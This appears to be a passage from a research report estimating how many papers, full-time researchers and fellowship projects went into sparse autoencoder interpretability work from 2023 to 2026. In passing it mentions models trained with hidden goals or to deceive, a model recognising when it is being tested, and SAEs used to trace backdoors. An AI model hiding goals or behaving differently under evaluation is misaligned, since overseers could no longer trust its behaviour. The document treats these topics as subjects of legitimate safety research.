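| 2024 | 3 | 5 |
| 2025 | 8 | 16 |
| 2026, to early October | 8 | 22 |

*(Own count.)*

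The narrow count is the same in 2025 and 2026, while the broad count rises by more than a third. Most of the growth comes from papers that apply SAEs to practical tasks, such as detecting hallucinations, removing dangerous knowledge from models, tracing hidden backdoors, choosing training data and improving search. A survey of language processing will tend to include applications like these, so the shift toward applications may be weaker in the literature as a whole.

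Research on the method itself continued into 2026. *ClasSAE* proposed another variant in October. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, published at ICML 2026, Chanin audited *SAEBench*, which he calls the de facto standard test suite. He repeated the tests on the same SAE with different random seeds, compared the scores with known answers on synthetic SAEs, and checked whether the scores distinguished SAEs at different stages of training. Two of the suite's measures failed more than one of these checks, and even the most reliable measure was poor at distinguishing variants of the same design.

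The flat narrow count is consistent with Google DeepMind's decision in 2025 to deprioritise fundamental SAE research. The broad count rose, but papers take very different amounts of work, so there were not necessarily more specialists working on SAEs in 2026.

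## How many people worked on them full time?

The most direct public estimate comes from Shallow Review, the annual survey of AI safety research, which gives 50–100 full-time equivalents (FTEs) in 2025, up from 10–50 in 2024. Our own calculation from the number of papers, explained below, gives about 40 FTEs in 2024 and 60 in 2025. It depends heavily on how many months each author spent on a paper, which nobody seems to have measured.

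### What the annual reviews estimate

Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) is the third and latest edition in the series. Each edition divides the field into research agendas and gives an FTE estimate for most of them. The entry closest to SAEs has changed over the years.

| Edition | Closest entry | Estimated FTEs |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Ambitious mech interp (no separate entry for SAEs) | 80? |
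| 2024 | Sparse coding | 10–50 |
| 2025 | Sparse coding | 50–100 |

The question mark after 80 is in the original. The 2023 entry covered people at Anthropic, Apollo, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and smaller organisations who wanted to reconstruct a model's algorithms circuit by circuit. The entry lists Anthropic's first SAE results among the outputs, so some of the 80 were working on SAEs, but there is no way to tell how many. The lower 2024 figure covers a narrower subject, so it does not mean that anyone left.

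The narrower entry does not contain all the SAE work either. *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2024* also has a general interpretability entry, with 100+ FTEs, that lists dictionary learning among its outputs and overlaps with the other interpretability entries. In the 2025 review, a paper on crosscoders by Julian Minder and colleagues appears under both sparse coding and model diffing, the study of what changes inside a model during fine-tuning. At least three other crosscoder projects appear only under other headings. Adding the entries together would therefore count some people twice, but using only the sparse coding entry would leave some out.

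The bands are also so wide that they fit both a constant workforce of 50 people and growth from 10 people to 100. The midpoints, 30 and 75, would mean the workforce grew by a factor of 2.5, but the reviewers gave no midpoints and may not have thought them more likely than the ends of the bands.

Searches in early October 2026 found no 2026 edition, which isn't surprising because the 2025 edition came out in December and covers the year to 30 November. Its authors told a reader they were thinking of updating the review in real time instead of annually.

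### How the reviewers worked

The reviewers used only public information and spent about an hour on each entry in 2024 and about two hours in 2025. They warn that they lack specialist knowledge of almost all the subjects.

In 2024 they collected every post on the Alignment Forum, reviewed the top 100 by karma (the site's voting score) and novelty, and searched arXiv and machine-learning conferences. In 2025 they used software to collect about 3,300 candidate links and a language model to sort them, then went through them by hand. They asked ten friends in AI safety to review the draft and 50 technical researchers to check the parts they knew best.

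Shallow Review's methodology page describes the search for papers in detail but gives no procedure for estimating FTEs, so the figures are best treated as informed guesses that some specialists had a chance to correct. Mistakes still got through. After the 2025 edition came out, someone from AE Studio pointed out that the three papers in the company's entry had working links but titles that did not exist, apparently invented by a language model. The entry now has the real titles.

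A bigger problem for SAEs is that the reviewers' arXiv search only covered papers with "AI alignment", "AI safety" or "steerability" in the title or abstract, plus everything by about 120 safety researchers. A university group that used SAEs to study grammar, say, and never mentioned safety could easily be missing. The manual additions would have caught some of this work, but the FTE estimate probably still overrepresents people in the AI safety community.

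The list of papers gives a rough check on the 2025 figure. The Shallow Review page on sparse coding has 43 works with named authors, although the heading in the full review gives 44. They have 162 different authors across 230 author places (own count). If these people did all the work, 50–100 FTEs would mean they spent an average of 31% to 62% of the year on SAEs. That seems high for a group that includes many supervisors and occasional collaborators. The upper half of that range is hard to justify unless many people not on the list also worked on SAEs.

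### An estimate from papers

Another way to estimate the effort is to start with the papers and work back to the time they took:

$$\text{person-years} = \frac{\text{papers} \times \text{authors per paper} \times \text{months per author}}{12}$$

The table gives three versions for 2023–2025. The last column shows the effect of changing one input from its low to its high value while the other two stay at their middle values.

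| Input | Low | Middle | High | Person-years if only this input changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Papers and posts | 76 | 110 | 200 | 67–177 |
| Authors per paper | 4.0 | 5.3 | 6.7 | 73–123 |
| Months per author, per paper | 1 | 2 | 4 | 49–194 |
| **Total person-years** | **25** | **97** | **447** | |

*(Own calculation.)*

The low estimate of 76 papers is the bottom of the previous section's range without web posts, and the middle estimate of 110 is the middle of the range that includes them. The high estimate of 200 is an assumption that allows for papers on SAEs trained on images or biological data, and for papers that the surveys missed.

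The works on the Shallow Review list have an average of 5.3 authors. The low and high values are two standard errors either side of that average, a rough allowance for having only 43 works. The median is four, but the calculation uses the average so that the few papers with very long author lists are fully counted. *Circuit Tracing*, *Priors in Time* and *SAEBench* account for 58 of the 230 names on the author lists. Nearly all of the 43 works are from late 2024 and 2025, so using the same average for earlier work is another assumption.

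The months per author are entirely assumed. Some imaginary four-author papers show what the values mean:

- For an average of about one month, the lead author works half time for five months and the other three spend half a day a week on the paper.
- For about two months, the lead author works full time for five months, a second author works half time, and two supervisors spend half a day a week on it.
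- For about four months, two authors work full time for seven months, again with two supervisors at half a day a week.

All three are believable for individual papers, and two months seems a reasonable guess for the average, but it can't be right for everyone. Neel Nanda is an author of 12 of the listed works and would have needed 24 months to spend two months on each.

This assumption also affects the total most. Raising it from one month to four quadruples the total, while going from the low to the high end of the range multiplies the total by 2.6 for papers and 1.7 for authors. Asking a few dozen SAE authors how long they spent on their last paper would therefore improve the estimate more than counting papers more carefully.

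The extreme totals are unlikely because each needs all three inputs to be at the same end of their ranges. Even so, the middle figure of 97 person-years could easily be too low or too high by a factor of two. It also leaves out work that never led to a paper or post. If that was a fifth of all SAE work, the total would be 121 person-years.

### From person-years to people in each year

Ninety-seven person-years over three years is the equivalent of about 32 people working full time, but that average is misleading because so little of the work was from 2023. One way to divide the total by year is in proportion to the corrected counts from the survey by Lamsiyah and colleagues, which are 2 works for 2023, 24 for 2024 and 45 for 2025.

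Those counts are by year of publication. With a four-month delay between work and publication, a third of each year's papers report work done in the previous year. The third column of the table below counts those papers in the previous year. For work done in late 2025, it uses the 2026 rate of about 48 works a year.

| Year | FTEs by publication date | FTEs by when the work was done | Shallow Review |
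|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 3 | 13 | No SAE entry |
| 2024 | 33 | 42 | 10–50 |
| 2025 | 62 | 63 | 50–100 |

*(Own calculation, using the middle inputs.)*

The third column adds up to 118 person-years rather than 97 because it includes work done in late 2025 on papers published in 2026, and leaves out almost nothing at the start of 2023. The correction matters most for 2023, when researchers were already working on the papers published in early 2024.

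Both of the later figures fall inside the reviewers' bands, which is encouraging but not strong evidence, because the match depends on assuming an average of two months per author. At one month, the 2025 figure would be about 32, well below the band, and at four months it would be 126, well above it. Both years match only if the average is between about 1.6 and 2.4 months.

The growth between the two years is more reliable than the totals. If the average author spent as long on a paper in 2025 as in 2024, the number of months and the number of authors cancel out, and the increase is about 50% whether the true totals are 20 and 30 or 80 and 120. This still assumes that the survey covered a similar share of the work from each year.

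### Other headcounts

No other published headcount for SAE research seems usable. A machine-written wiki gives 150–200 full-time equivalents and $75–150 million a year, but no source for either figure turned up, so neither can be relied on.

The closest alternative is Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), which counts people by organisation instead of by agenda. McAleese estimates that the equivalent of 604 people worked full time on technical AI safety at 67 active organisations in 2025. For each organisation, he looked at team pages, LinkedIn profiles and published work, then made what he calls an intuitive guess.

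He gives each organisation only one category, and there is no category for SAEs. The ten organisations labelled interpretability have 122 full-time equivalents in total (my sum), including 40 at Anthropic, 29 at the start-up Goodfire and 12 in David Bau's research group.

The 122 is not an accurate count of interpretability researchers either. The table lists all 40 people at Anthropic under interpretability, although the company does other kinds of safety research. It lists all 30 at Google DeepMind under miscellaneous research, although McAleese says in the comments that he meant to include its mechanistic interpretability team. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group whose members wrote several of the SAE papers on the Shallow Review list, is under language-model safety. The first error makes the count too high and the other two make it too low, and the table doesn't show which effect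 is larger.

The total may also be too low. One commenter put Google DeepMind's safety team at more than 40. Another noticed that McAleese had raised his estimates for earlier years, including 2016, which went from fewer than 50 researchers to more than 100. The commenter suggested that if McAleese was still missing people at first and finding them later, the current total might need to rise by 50% to 100%. McAleese replied that the revision came partly from a change in his model. He used to assume that an organisation started with one person and grew steadily, but he now uses its current size for every year since it was founded.

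The table also leaves out some academics. It names some university groups, but it doesn't count a doctoral student who spends a year on SAEs in an unlisted language-processing group. So more people may have worked on SAEs than the table suggests, even if every number in it is correct. If 50–100 FTEs worked on SAEs in 2025, they would be equivalent to 8% to 17% of McAleese's total for technical AI safety.

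### Why did the estimate rise when Google DeepMind cut back?

The estimate for SAEs went up in 2025, even though Google DeepMind's interpretability team deprioritised fundamental SAE research that year. Arb Research knew about the decision, and the 2025 review lists the team's post among the critiques of sparse coding.

The review had about 200 links in 2023, 300 in 2024 and 800 in 2025, most likely because the reviewers looked harder. The review gives two reasons for the increase: "We looked harder and the field has grown." It puts the field's growth at around 20% a year. At that rate, 300 links would have become 360, so the remaining factor of about 2.2 would have come from searching harder (own calculation).

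The sparse coding entry grew at almost the same rate as the whole review. It had 17 outputs in 2024 and 44 in 2025, growing by a factor of 2.6, compared with 2.7 for all links (own count). The midpoint of the FTE band rose by a factor of 2.5. If the reviewers based their guesses partly on how many papers and names they had found, which would be natural, the better search could explain most of the rise in the FTE estimate.

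The FTE estimates for other subjects also changed by implausible amounts. The estimate for red-teaming, where researchers attack models to find weaknesses, rose from 10–50 to 100+. The estimate for post-training work on model behaviour fell from 1000+ to ">500 in some sense", but it's hard to believe that AI companies halved the number of people doing this in 2025. A workforce of 1,200 would fit both figures, so the estimate may have changed this much without any change in the number of people.

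Some SAE work also moved between categories, because the reviewers rebuilt their taxonomy in 2025 around types of solution and relied less on well-known people and groups. *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2024* lists a paper on feature-aligned SAEs by Luke Marks and colleagues under David Krueger's research group, which has its own estimate of 1–10 FTEs. The 2025 review lists the same paper under sparse coding. EleutherAI's interpretability team had a separate entry with 6 FTEs in 2024, and in 2025 five papers by its member Nora Belrose are under sparse coding. Moving people like these into the sparse coding entry would raise its estimate even if nobody new started working on SAEs.

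There was probably some real growth as well. The calculation from papers gives an increase of about 50%, though it relies on a single survey. McAleese estimates growth of 21% a year for all of technical AI safety, but his model keeps each organisation's size fixed, so the estimate includes new organisations but not hiring at existing ones.

Google DeepMind's decision could easily have been too small to show up against this growth. The team deprioritised fundamental research on SAEs, not all use of them, and the review's year began in November 2024, about four months before the decision. The 2025 band is 50 FTEs wide, and McAleese counts only 30 people in all of Google DeepMind's technical safety research. If the true total was 90, the whole team could have stopped working on SAEs and the total would still have been within the band.

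If better searching explains most of the rise, the 2024 estimate may be too low, since most of the extra people the reviewers found in 2025 were already working on sparse autoencoders in 2024. If 50–100 FTEs is right for 2025 and the real growth was 20–50%, the 2024 figure would be between 33 and 83 FTEs (own calculation), which is in the upper part of the reviewers' 10–50 band or above it.

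## How much of the large laboratories' interpretability staff worked on them?

Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, which had about seven to ten people, spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders (SAEs) and moved most of its effort to other topics in 2025. This is the best-documented case because team members have described how they spent their time. For Anthropic and OpenAI, published papers show that staff worked on SAEs but give only a rough idea of how many.

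### Why author lists overstate full-time staff

A paper's author list normally includes everyone who worked on it full time, along with people who worked on it part time. The number of authors is therefore an upper bound on the number of full-time staff, and it can be far too high. Under the illustrative assumptions used earlier for *SAEBench*, its fifteen authors did as much work over six months as 3.3 people working full time.

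Counting advisers makes the bound looser. Shah and Farquhar (2026) write in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* that Google DeepMind's AGI Safety and Alignment Team advised over 70 pieces of outside research in two years. A Google DeepMind name on a paper may therefore mean only that someone gave occasional advice.

The bound also covers only one paper, and other staff at the same laboratory may have been working on other SAE projects. A better estimate requires the size of the team and the share of its time spent on SAEs.

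### Google DeepMind's move to SAEs

Google DeepMind's team was doing other kinds of interpretability research before it took up SAEs. Shah, Farquhar and Dragan (2024), in *AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind*, list four earlier projects:

- A study of Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, traced how the model gets from knowing the answer to a multiple-choice question to naming the right letter.
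- *Fact Finding* was an attempt to work out how a model's early layers recall facts, which fell short of its main goal.
- AtP* is a fast approximate method for finding which parts of a model matter for a particular behaviour.
- Tracr builds artificial models whose workings are known in advance, so that researchers can test interpretability tools on them.

By April 2024, both main goals of Google DeepMind's interpretability team were about SAEs. The progress update that announced these goals covered seven topics, six of them about SAEs (own count). The seventh was software for recording and changing a model's activations, which the team described as useful for interpretability in general.

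Much of the SAE work in the update was about training and testing the method. The team tried a technique from Anthropic for reducing the number of dead features. It did worse than the existing technique, though a modified version was competitive. The team also replaced the SAE's encoder with a slower calculation to find out whether the encoder or the dictionary was causing poor results. It also returned to Tracr as a possible source of test models for SAEs, but had trouble making Tracr's models realistic enough.

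The change from the earlier projects is too large to be an accident of how the team divided up its update. But six topics out of seven doesn't mean that SAEs took six-sevenths of the team's time, because some of the topics were small replications and software can take months.

### How many people were on the team?

The wider AGI safety and alignment team had between 30 and 50 people in 2024, depending on who counts as a member, according to a team member's reply to a reader. Shah and colleagues say that it grew by 39% in 2023 and by another 37% in the first part of 2024. That would put it at 22–36 people at the start of 2024 and 16–26 at the start of 2023 (own calculation). Interpretability was one part of the team's work, which also included tests for dangerous capabilities and methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors.

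The best evidence of the interpretability team's size is who signed its publications. The March 2025 post by Smith and colleagues has eight authors, including Rohin Shah, who leads the wider safety team. The other seven may have worked mainly on interpretability. Arb Research lists eight authors for the team's December 2025 post on its new strategy, six of whom had signed the March post (own count). Gemma Scope has ten authors. Seven to ten people is therefore a reasonable range for the team in 2024, although some members may not have signed any of the three publications.

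Google DeepMind had other interpretability staff besides these people. In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, team leader Neel Nanda mentioned another interpretability team at the company, run by Been Kim. Its research included teaching chess grandmasters a concept from the chess program AlphaZero. The estimates below cover only Nanda's team, so they would overstate the SAE share if applied to all of the company's interpretability staff.

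*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) says that Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent "much of 2024" on SAEs. The day after it was published, Nanda said "most of 2024" in a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025). Neither phrase is a measurement, but together they suggest that the team spent perhaps 50% to 90% of its time that year on SAEs.

Seven people spending half their time on SAEs would make 3.5 FTEs, and ten people spending 90% of theirs would make 9 (own calculation). That is 8% to 21% of the roughly 42 FTEs estimated earlier for all SAE research in 2024, a substantial share for one team. If the 42-FTE estimate is about right, though, most of the work happened elsewhere.

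### The decision to deprioritise

On 24 February 2025, according to Nanda's list of posts, Google DeepMind advertised for an interpretability researcher and said that the team had "recently de-prioritised" SAE research because of disappointing results. The team published its full explanation on 26 March, at least a month after deciding to cut back.

The main experiment in that explanation tested whether SAEs could help detect harmful requests, including requests disguised in ways the detector had not been trained on. Smith and colleagues found that a linear probe, a simple classifier trained directly on the model's activations, was nearly perfect and did better than detectors built from SAE features.

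Smith and colleagues said this result alone was not enough to change direction. Other researchers had found negative results for SAEs in probing, steering and unlearning (removing particular knowledge from a model). The successes with clear comparisons to simpler methods were mostly in narrow or artificial settings. Smith and colleagues also thought some known flaws in SAEs might never go away, and speculated that the interpretability community had somewhat over-invested in the method.

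The team still thought SAEs were useful for investigating unexplained behaviour, and had used them to find a mistake in its own data. Only the harmless examples contained questions, so a detector could have scored well based on question marks alone. Smith and colleagues recommended less work on small improvements to the trade-off between accurate reconstruction and sparsity, and more on why SAEs fail at practical tasks.

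Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, questioned whether the main experiment was about SAEs at all. He argued that even an SAE that perfectly separated a model's concepts might not produce a better detector, because a detector that relies on only a few concepts may not work better on new kinds of examples. He also thought that when a simple method outside interpretability beats SAEs, researchers should usually lower their expectations for interpretability as a whole, and he counted linear probes used only as classifiers as such a method.

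Google DeepMind's side replied that the decision rested on several failed applications and a growing list of technical problems, and that good uses for SAEs should have been easier to find if they were as useful as people had hoped. The disagreement matters for staffing because researchers should move to other interpretability methods if the problem is specific to SAEs, but some should consider leaving interpretability if Marks is right about what the simple methods show.

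### What the team did next

The team did some of both. In March 2025 it planned to study what changes inside a model during fine-tuning, models deliberately trained to deceive, and models that reason at length before answering. It was also setting up a small applied interpretability group, starting with Arthur Conmy and one new employee. The job advertisement said the new employee would spend about half their time on new research and half on applying existing methods.

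By December 2025 the Google DeepMind team was calling its new approach pragmatic interpretability. Researchers choose a problem that matters for the safety of advanced AI, find a task on current models that measures progress on it, and try the simplest methods first. If they start from curiosity instead, they set a time limit, ideally two weeks, and then look for a task that can test what they think they have found. The team gave SAEs as an example of what can go wrong without such tests, because it had spent the first months improving measures of reconstruction and sparsity without learning much about whether SAEs were useful.

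The change makes the SAE share of interpretability staff harder to calculate after 2024. The team considered whether its new approach is still mechanistic interpretability and wrote, "We would say no, it is not." Someone who moved from SAEs to monitoring tools might have the same job title and manager but no longer count as a mechanistic interpretability researcher. Removing such people from both the SAE count and the total makes the SAE share fall proportionally less than the number of people working on SAEs.

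Some SAE work continued. Shah and Farquhar say that the team moved "most of our effort" to other topics, but in December 2025 it released Gemma Scope 2, which includes SAEs and a type of transcoder. If ten people spent 90% of their time on SAEs in January and February and half of it in the remaining ten months, the total for the year would be 1.5 + 4.2 = 5.7 FTEs (own calculation). This is a rough ceiling. The true figure is probably well below it, because if most of the effort moved elsewhere, at most half stayed on SAEs.

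### Anthropic

Stephen McAleese's estimate for Anthropic, 40 FTEs in 2025, is much larger but is worse evidence about SAEs. It includes the company's other safety research, so it is too broad to use as the size of the interpretability team.

Anthropic's circuit-tracing papers, its best-known interpretability work of 2025, belong in the broad count but not the narrow one. The researchers studied how a language model arrives at its output, mainly using cross-layer transcoders, whose features can affect several later layers. They then drew graphs of how these features influence each other and the model's answer.

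This classification greatly affects how much SAE work Anthropic appears to have done. Both counts include the 2023 and 2024 papers by Bricken, Templeton and their colleagues. Someone using the narrow count could conclude that Anthropic's staff were leaving SAEs in 2025, when some had moved to a closely related method. The broad count would include those staff in all three years.

*Circuit Tracing* has 27 authors. If, for illustration, nine of them worked on it full time and the other eighteen gave it a tenth of their time, the effort would be 10.8 FTEs while the project lasted (own calculation). The maximum of 27 FTEs applies only to this paper, because other Anthropic staff could have been working on other SAE projects at the same time.

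Some of Anthropic's other work in 2025 used simpler methods than SAEs. Nanda told 80,000 Hours that Hoagy Cunningham, first author of one of the founding SAE papers, had tested probes at Anthropic for detecting dangerous requests. Another team, led by Jack Lindsey, wanted to stop Claude Sonnet 4.5 from recognising that it was being tested. According to Google DeepMind, subtracting a direction calculated from one pair of contrasting prompts worked best, and SAEs did not beat it.

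A project led by Marks is harder to classify. Several teams competed to discover a hidden goal that researchers had trained into a model, but only some could use SAEs. One of the teams with SAEs won easily. One could reasonably count the paper as SAE work, but a count of SAE researchers should exclude the competitors who couldn't use them. Examples like these make it unsafe to assume that all of Anthropic's interpretability researchers worked on SAEs, even under the broad definition.

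### Safety papers from three companies

The laboratories can also be compared by their publications, though this counts papers instead of people. For *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) searched for papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. They included papers from the companies' websites and papers whose first author listed one of the companies as an affiliation. They read titles and abstracts, assigned each paper to the one category that fitted best, and used a language model to check their choices.

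They classed 19 of the 80 papers they found, or 24%, as mechanistic interpretability. The only larger category, with 31 papers, was improving human feedback (training models on people's judgements of their answers).

The number for Anthropic is less certain. Delaney and colleagues say that the company produced 12 of the 17 interpretability papers, but their own total for the category is 19. The 17 may be left over from an earlier version of the review, which missed some papers because of a coding error. Depending on which companies produced the two missing papers, Anthropic published between 12 and 14 of the 19, or 63% to 74% (own calculation). Even 12 is more than the other two companies published combined. Delaney and colleagues suggest that this focus may come from Anthropic's values and history, so other AI companies may not have had a similar mix of staff.

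The review has no category for SAEs, so it can't show how much of this research was about them. The three companies published at least five SAE papers within the period: one each by Bricken, Templeton, Gao and their colleagues, and Google DeepMind's papers on gated and JumpReLU SAEs. If the reviewers included all five, SAEs were the subject of at least 26% of the interpretability papers (own calculation). That figure would measure the share of papers rather than staff, and for 20 of the period's 31 months the first founding paper on SAEs in language models had not yet appeared.

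The period also ends just before the release of Gemma Scope and well before Google DeepMind changed direction. The review excludes research that a company published in a form other than a paper, so it probably omits the April 2024 progress update, one of the clearest signs of what Google DeepMind's team was doing. It also omits papers that began as outside projects, unless the first author listed one of the companies as an affiliation or the company posted the paper on its website.

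Interpretability's share of the safety staff may be smaller than its 24% share of the papers. Delaney and colleagues point out that companies can publish interpretability research with relatively little risk, while publishing some work on defending models against attacks could help the attackers. Companies may therefore hold back more of their other safety research.

### OpenAI

OpenAI's share is the hardest of the three to estimate. The 2024 paper by Gao and colleagues shows that some OpenAI researchers worked on SAEs, but the enormous size of the dictionary they trained mostly reflects their computing power, not the number of people involved.

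The review of company papers suggests that OpenAI published little interpretability research up to July 2024. Anthropic accounts for 12 of the interpretability papers, which leaves five to seven for OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Shah and colleagues list five Google DeepMind papers that would fit the category: the Chinchilla study, AtP*, Tracr and the two new SAE designs. If the reviewers counted all or most of these, only a few papers can have come from OpenAI (own calculation). This doesn't support a staff estimate, because the team could have been small or could have been larger and published little.

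### Goodfire and EleutherAI

Goodfire and EleutherAI are much smaller organisations, but they may have devoted a larger share of their staff to interpretability. McAleese counts all 29 of Goodfire's FTEs as interpretability staff. That count may be too high, since a company also needs people to build and sell its product, and those who did work on interpretability did not necessarily work on SAEs.

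Shallow Review's sparse coding list includes five papers by Nora Belrose, so at least part of EleutherAI's interpretability team worked on SAEs. But five papers by one member don't show that five people worked on SAEs, or that all of the team's 6 FTEs went to them.

### Estimates by laboratory

A dash marks a figure that the evidence above is too weak to support.

| Laboratory | Date | Team size | People on SAEs | Quality of evidence |
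|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, wider safety team | 2024 | 30–50 people | – | Fair: a team member's own range |
| Google DeepMind, Nanda's team | 2024 | 7–10 people | 3.5–9 FTEs | Fair: author lists and the team's account of its time |
| Google DeepMind, Nanda's team | 2025 | About 8 people | Below 6 FTEs | Weak: a ceiling based on assumed time shares |
| Anthropic | 2025 | 40 FTEs, including other safety research | – | Weak: an outside estimate, and 27 authors on one broad-count paper |
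| OpenAI | 2024 | – | – | Very weak: papers only |
| Goodfire | 2025 | 29 FTEs | – | Weak: an outside estimate for the company |
| EleutherAI, interpretability team | 2024 | 6 FTEs | – | Weak: an outside estimate, with no division by topic |

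## What share of fellowship and mentorship projects did they take?

Probably 10–15% of the fellows at MATS, the best-documented mentorship programme, worked on sparse autoencoders (SAEs) in the winter of 2023–24, and about 20% did the next summer. Among the interpretability papers that MATS lists for those two cohorts, the share on SAEs rose from a third to about two-thirds (own count). No other cohort has a usable list, so the 2025 share is unknown.

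### Who decides what a newcomer works on?

MATS pairs people who are new to AI safety research with experienced researchers for about ten weeks of full-time work. The organisers pick the mentors and decide how many places each gets, up to a limit the mentor sets. The mentors then choose their own fellows. According to MATS's retrospective on Winter 2023–24, some mentors accepted a third of their applicants and one accepted 2.6%. Most mentors "shaped" their fellows' projects, while some assigned a topic or offered a list of topics.

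Some mentors take many more fellows than others, so one mentor can influence many projects. That winter, 63 fellows worked with about 20 mentors, roughly three each on average, but Neel Nanda had ten. His view of what was worth working on therefore affected 16% of the cohort.

Nanda also influenced people who never became fellows. On 20 November 2023, less than seven weeks after Bricken and colleagues published their SAE paper, he began training 30 people. The first three weeks included lectures that covered SAEs and a reading group on that paper. The trainees then spent two weeks on a research sprint in pairs, and Nanda chose his ten fellows mainly on how they did. The accepted pairs continued their sprint projects, so the topics for the following March were partly settled by Christmas.

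The organisers wrote that backing too many mentors with one style of research might "unintentionally steer the composition of the AI safety research field", since they had about 60 fellows and the field had about 500 technical researchers.

It's also possible that MATS mostly followed existing interest. Its staff said that interpretability was the most popular area among both the mentors and the fellows applying for later programmes. In a discussion of the Summer 2023 cohort, they said they had turned away only about two would-be mentors, so they had few other research areas to choose from. A commenter on the winter retrospective replied to this kind of argument that MATS selects both its mentors and its fellows, and so has a lot of influence over its fellows' interests.

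Popularity helps explain why so many fellows worked on interpretability, but it explains less well why they worked on SAEs. Of the 11 SAE papers listed for Summer 2024, eight have Nanda, Arthur Conmy or Lee Sharkey as a co-author (own count). These three were among about 40 mentors. Applicants may have sought them out to work on SAEs, but the supply of SAE projects still depended on very few people.

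### Interpretability's share of each cohort

| MATS cohort | Fellows | Mentors | Published share for interpretability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winter 2022–23 | 58 | 17 | Not found |
| Summer 2023 | 60 | 15 | One-fifth of final projects (mechanistic only) |
| Winter 2023–24 | 63 | 20 | 44% of research, 52% of presentations |
| Summer 2024 | About 90 | 40 | 35% of research (planned) |
| Winter 2024–25 | 80–90 | Not found | Not found |
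| Summer 2025 | 98 | 57 | Not found |

The fellow and mentor numbers come from several MATS pages, including *Winter 2023* for the first cohort in the table and *Summer 2025* for the last. The Winter 2024–25 figure is inferred from an announcement in which MATS (2025) reported about 80–90 scholars for each of the last two programmes.

The jump from a fifth to 44% looks like a response to the founding SAE papers, which came out between those two cohorts. Some of it may only reflect a change of definition, because the first figure covers mechanistic interpretability and the second covers interpretability in general. For Winter 2023–24, the 44% is interpretability's share of the fellows' research, while the 52% in a MATS summary is the share of presentations that featured interpretability at all.

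The planned fall to 35% in Summer 2024 was due to the organisers' priorities and the mentors available. One mentor counted 11 mechanistic interpretability mentors out of 39 for that summer, against roughly 8 out of 23 the winter before, so their share of mentors fell from 35% to 28%. Nanda objected that the number of fellows matters more than the number of mentors, and gave his own ten fellows as an example. Even at the planned 35%, the number of interpretability fellows would have risen slightly, from about 28 to about 32, because the cohort was much bigger (own calculation).

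### Counting the SAE projects

MATS has no public category for SAEs, but its pages for two cohorts list research outputs with abstracts. The page for the Winter 2023–24 cohort, titled *Winter 2024*, lists 19 outputs, and the page for Summer 2024 lists 35. The table below uses the broad count.

| Programme and cohort | Outputs listed | Interpretability | SAEs |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATS, Summer 2023 | No list found | – | – |
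| MATS, Winter 2023–24 | 19 | 9 | 3 |
| – with Nanda as an author | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| MATS, Summer 2024 | 35 | 17 | 11 |
| – with Nanda as an author | 7 | 7 | 5 |
| MATS, Winter 2024–25 | No list found | – | – |
| MATS, Summer 2025 | No list found | – | – |
| SPAR | Not examined | – | – |
| LASR Labs | Not examined | – | – |
| AI Safety Camp | Not examined | – | – |

*(Own count from titles and abstracts.)*

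The three winter papers are the main paper on transcoders, a study that applied SAEs to attention layers (the parts of a language model that move information between tokens), and a paper that introduced a new way to train SAEs. The new method trains an SAE to preserve the language model's output rather than copy its activations, which is meant to keep the SAE from learning features the model doesn't use.

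By summer the topics were more varied. Seven of the 11 papers are about SAEs themselves, including three on new designs such as the Switch SAE, which saves computing power by sending each activation to one of several smaller SAEs. Another covers SAEs trained on models that play chess and Othello, where researchers know in advance what some of the features should be, such as a knight on a particular square. In a paper led by Patrick Leask, SAEs trained on the feature directions of other SAEs split a feature for Einstein into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person", which is evidence against the hope that SAE features are a model's basic units.

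The other four papers apply SAEs to steering, hallucination, removing dangerous biological knowledge, and working out how a model learns a task from examples in its prompt. The paper on removing knowledge could be counted in either group, since its main result is that SAEs need to improve before they can compete with existing methods.

Of the other decisions, only whether to count *Gradient Routing* as interpretability was difficult. It is a method for confining a capability to one part of a network during training, and it isn't in the interpretability column for Winter 2023–24. If it were included, SAEs would account for 3 of 10 interpretability projects instead of 3 of 9.

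The table separates Nanda's projects from the rest because he was such a large part of the winter cohort. This count did not use a year-by-year list of his stream's projects, so the table uses papers that list him as an author. This substitute is imperfect, since one of his seven summer papers is a review with 29 authors. Even so, SAEs clearly spread beyond him. Without his papers, SAEs went from one of seven interpretability outputs in the winter to six of ten in the summer. The spread was partly to a close colleague, since two of those six papers list Conmy, who was on Nanda's team at Google DeepMind, as an author.

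### How many fellows was that?

MATS names the fellows on each paper separately from the other authors. The SAE papers have 6 different fellows from the winter cohort (10% of the cohort) and 16 from the summer cohort (18%).

Those are low figures, because they omit anyone whose SAE project is missing from the list. A second method starts with all the interpretability fellows and assumes that their projects had the same mix of topics as the listed papers:

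$$\text{SAE fellows} = \text{cohort} \times \text{interpretability share} \times \frac{\text{SAE outputs}}{\text{interpretability outputs}}$$

For the winter, this gives 63 × 0.44 × 3/9, or about 9 fellows (15% of the cohort). For the summer, it gives 90 × 0.35 × 11/17, or about 20 fellows (23%). The summer figure relies on a plan published before the programme began, and there is no evidence of whether MATS followed it.

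Interpretability seems to be over-represented among the listed summer outputs, and SAEs with it, since interpretability makes up 49% of those outputs but only 35% of the planned research. The simplest estimate of how many fellows worked on SAEs, which applies the SAE share of listed outputs (11 of 35) to the whole summer cohort, is therefore probably too high. It gives 28 fellows, which would leave only about four people doing any other kind of interpretability. That is hard to believe when six of the listed interpretability papers have nothing to do with SAEs.

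### From projects to person-years

The summer cohort is the better one for a worked example because it has more papers. Its 11 SAE papers have an average of two fellows each, and the programme lasted ten weeks:

$$\frac{11 \times 2 \times 10}{52} = 4.2 \text{ person-years}$$

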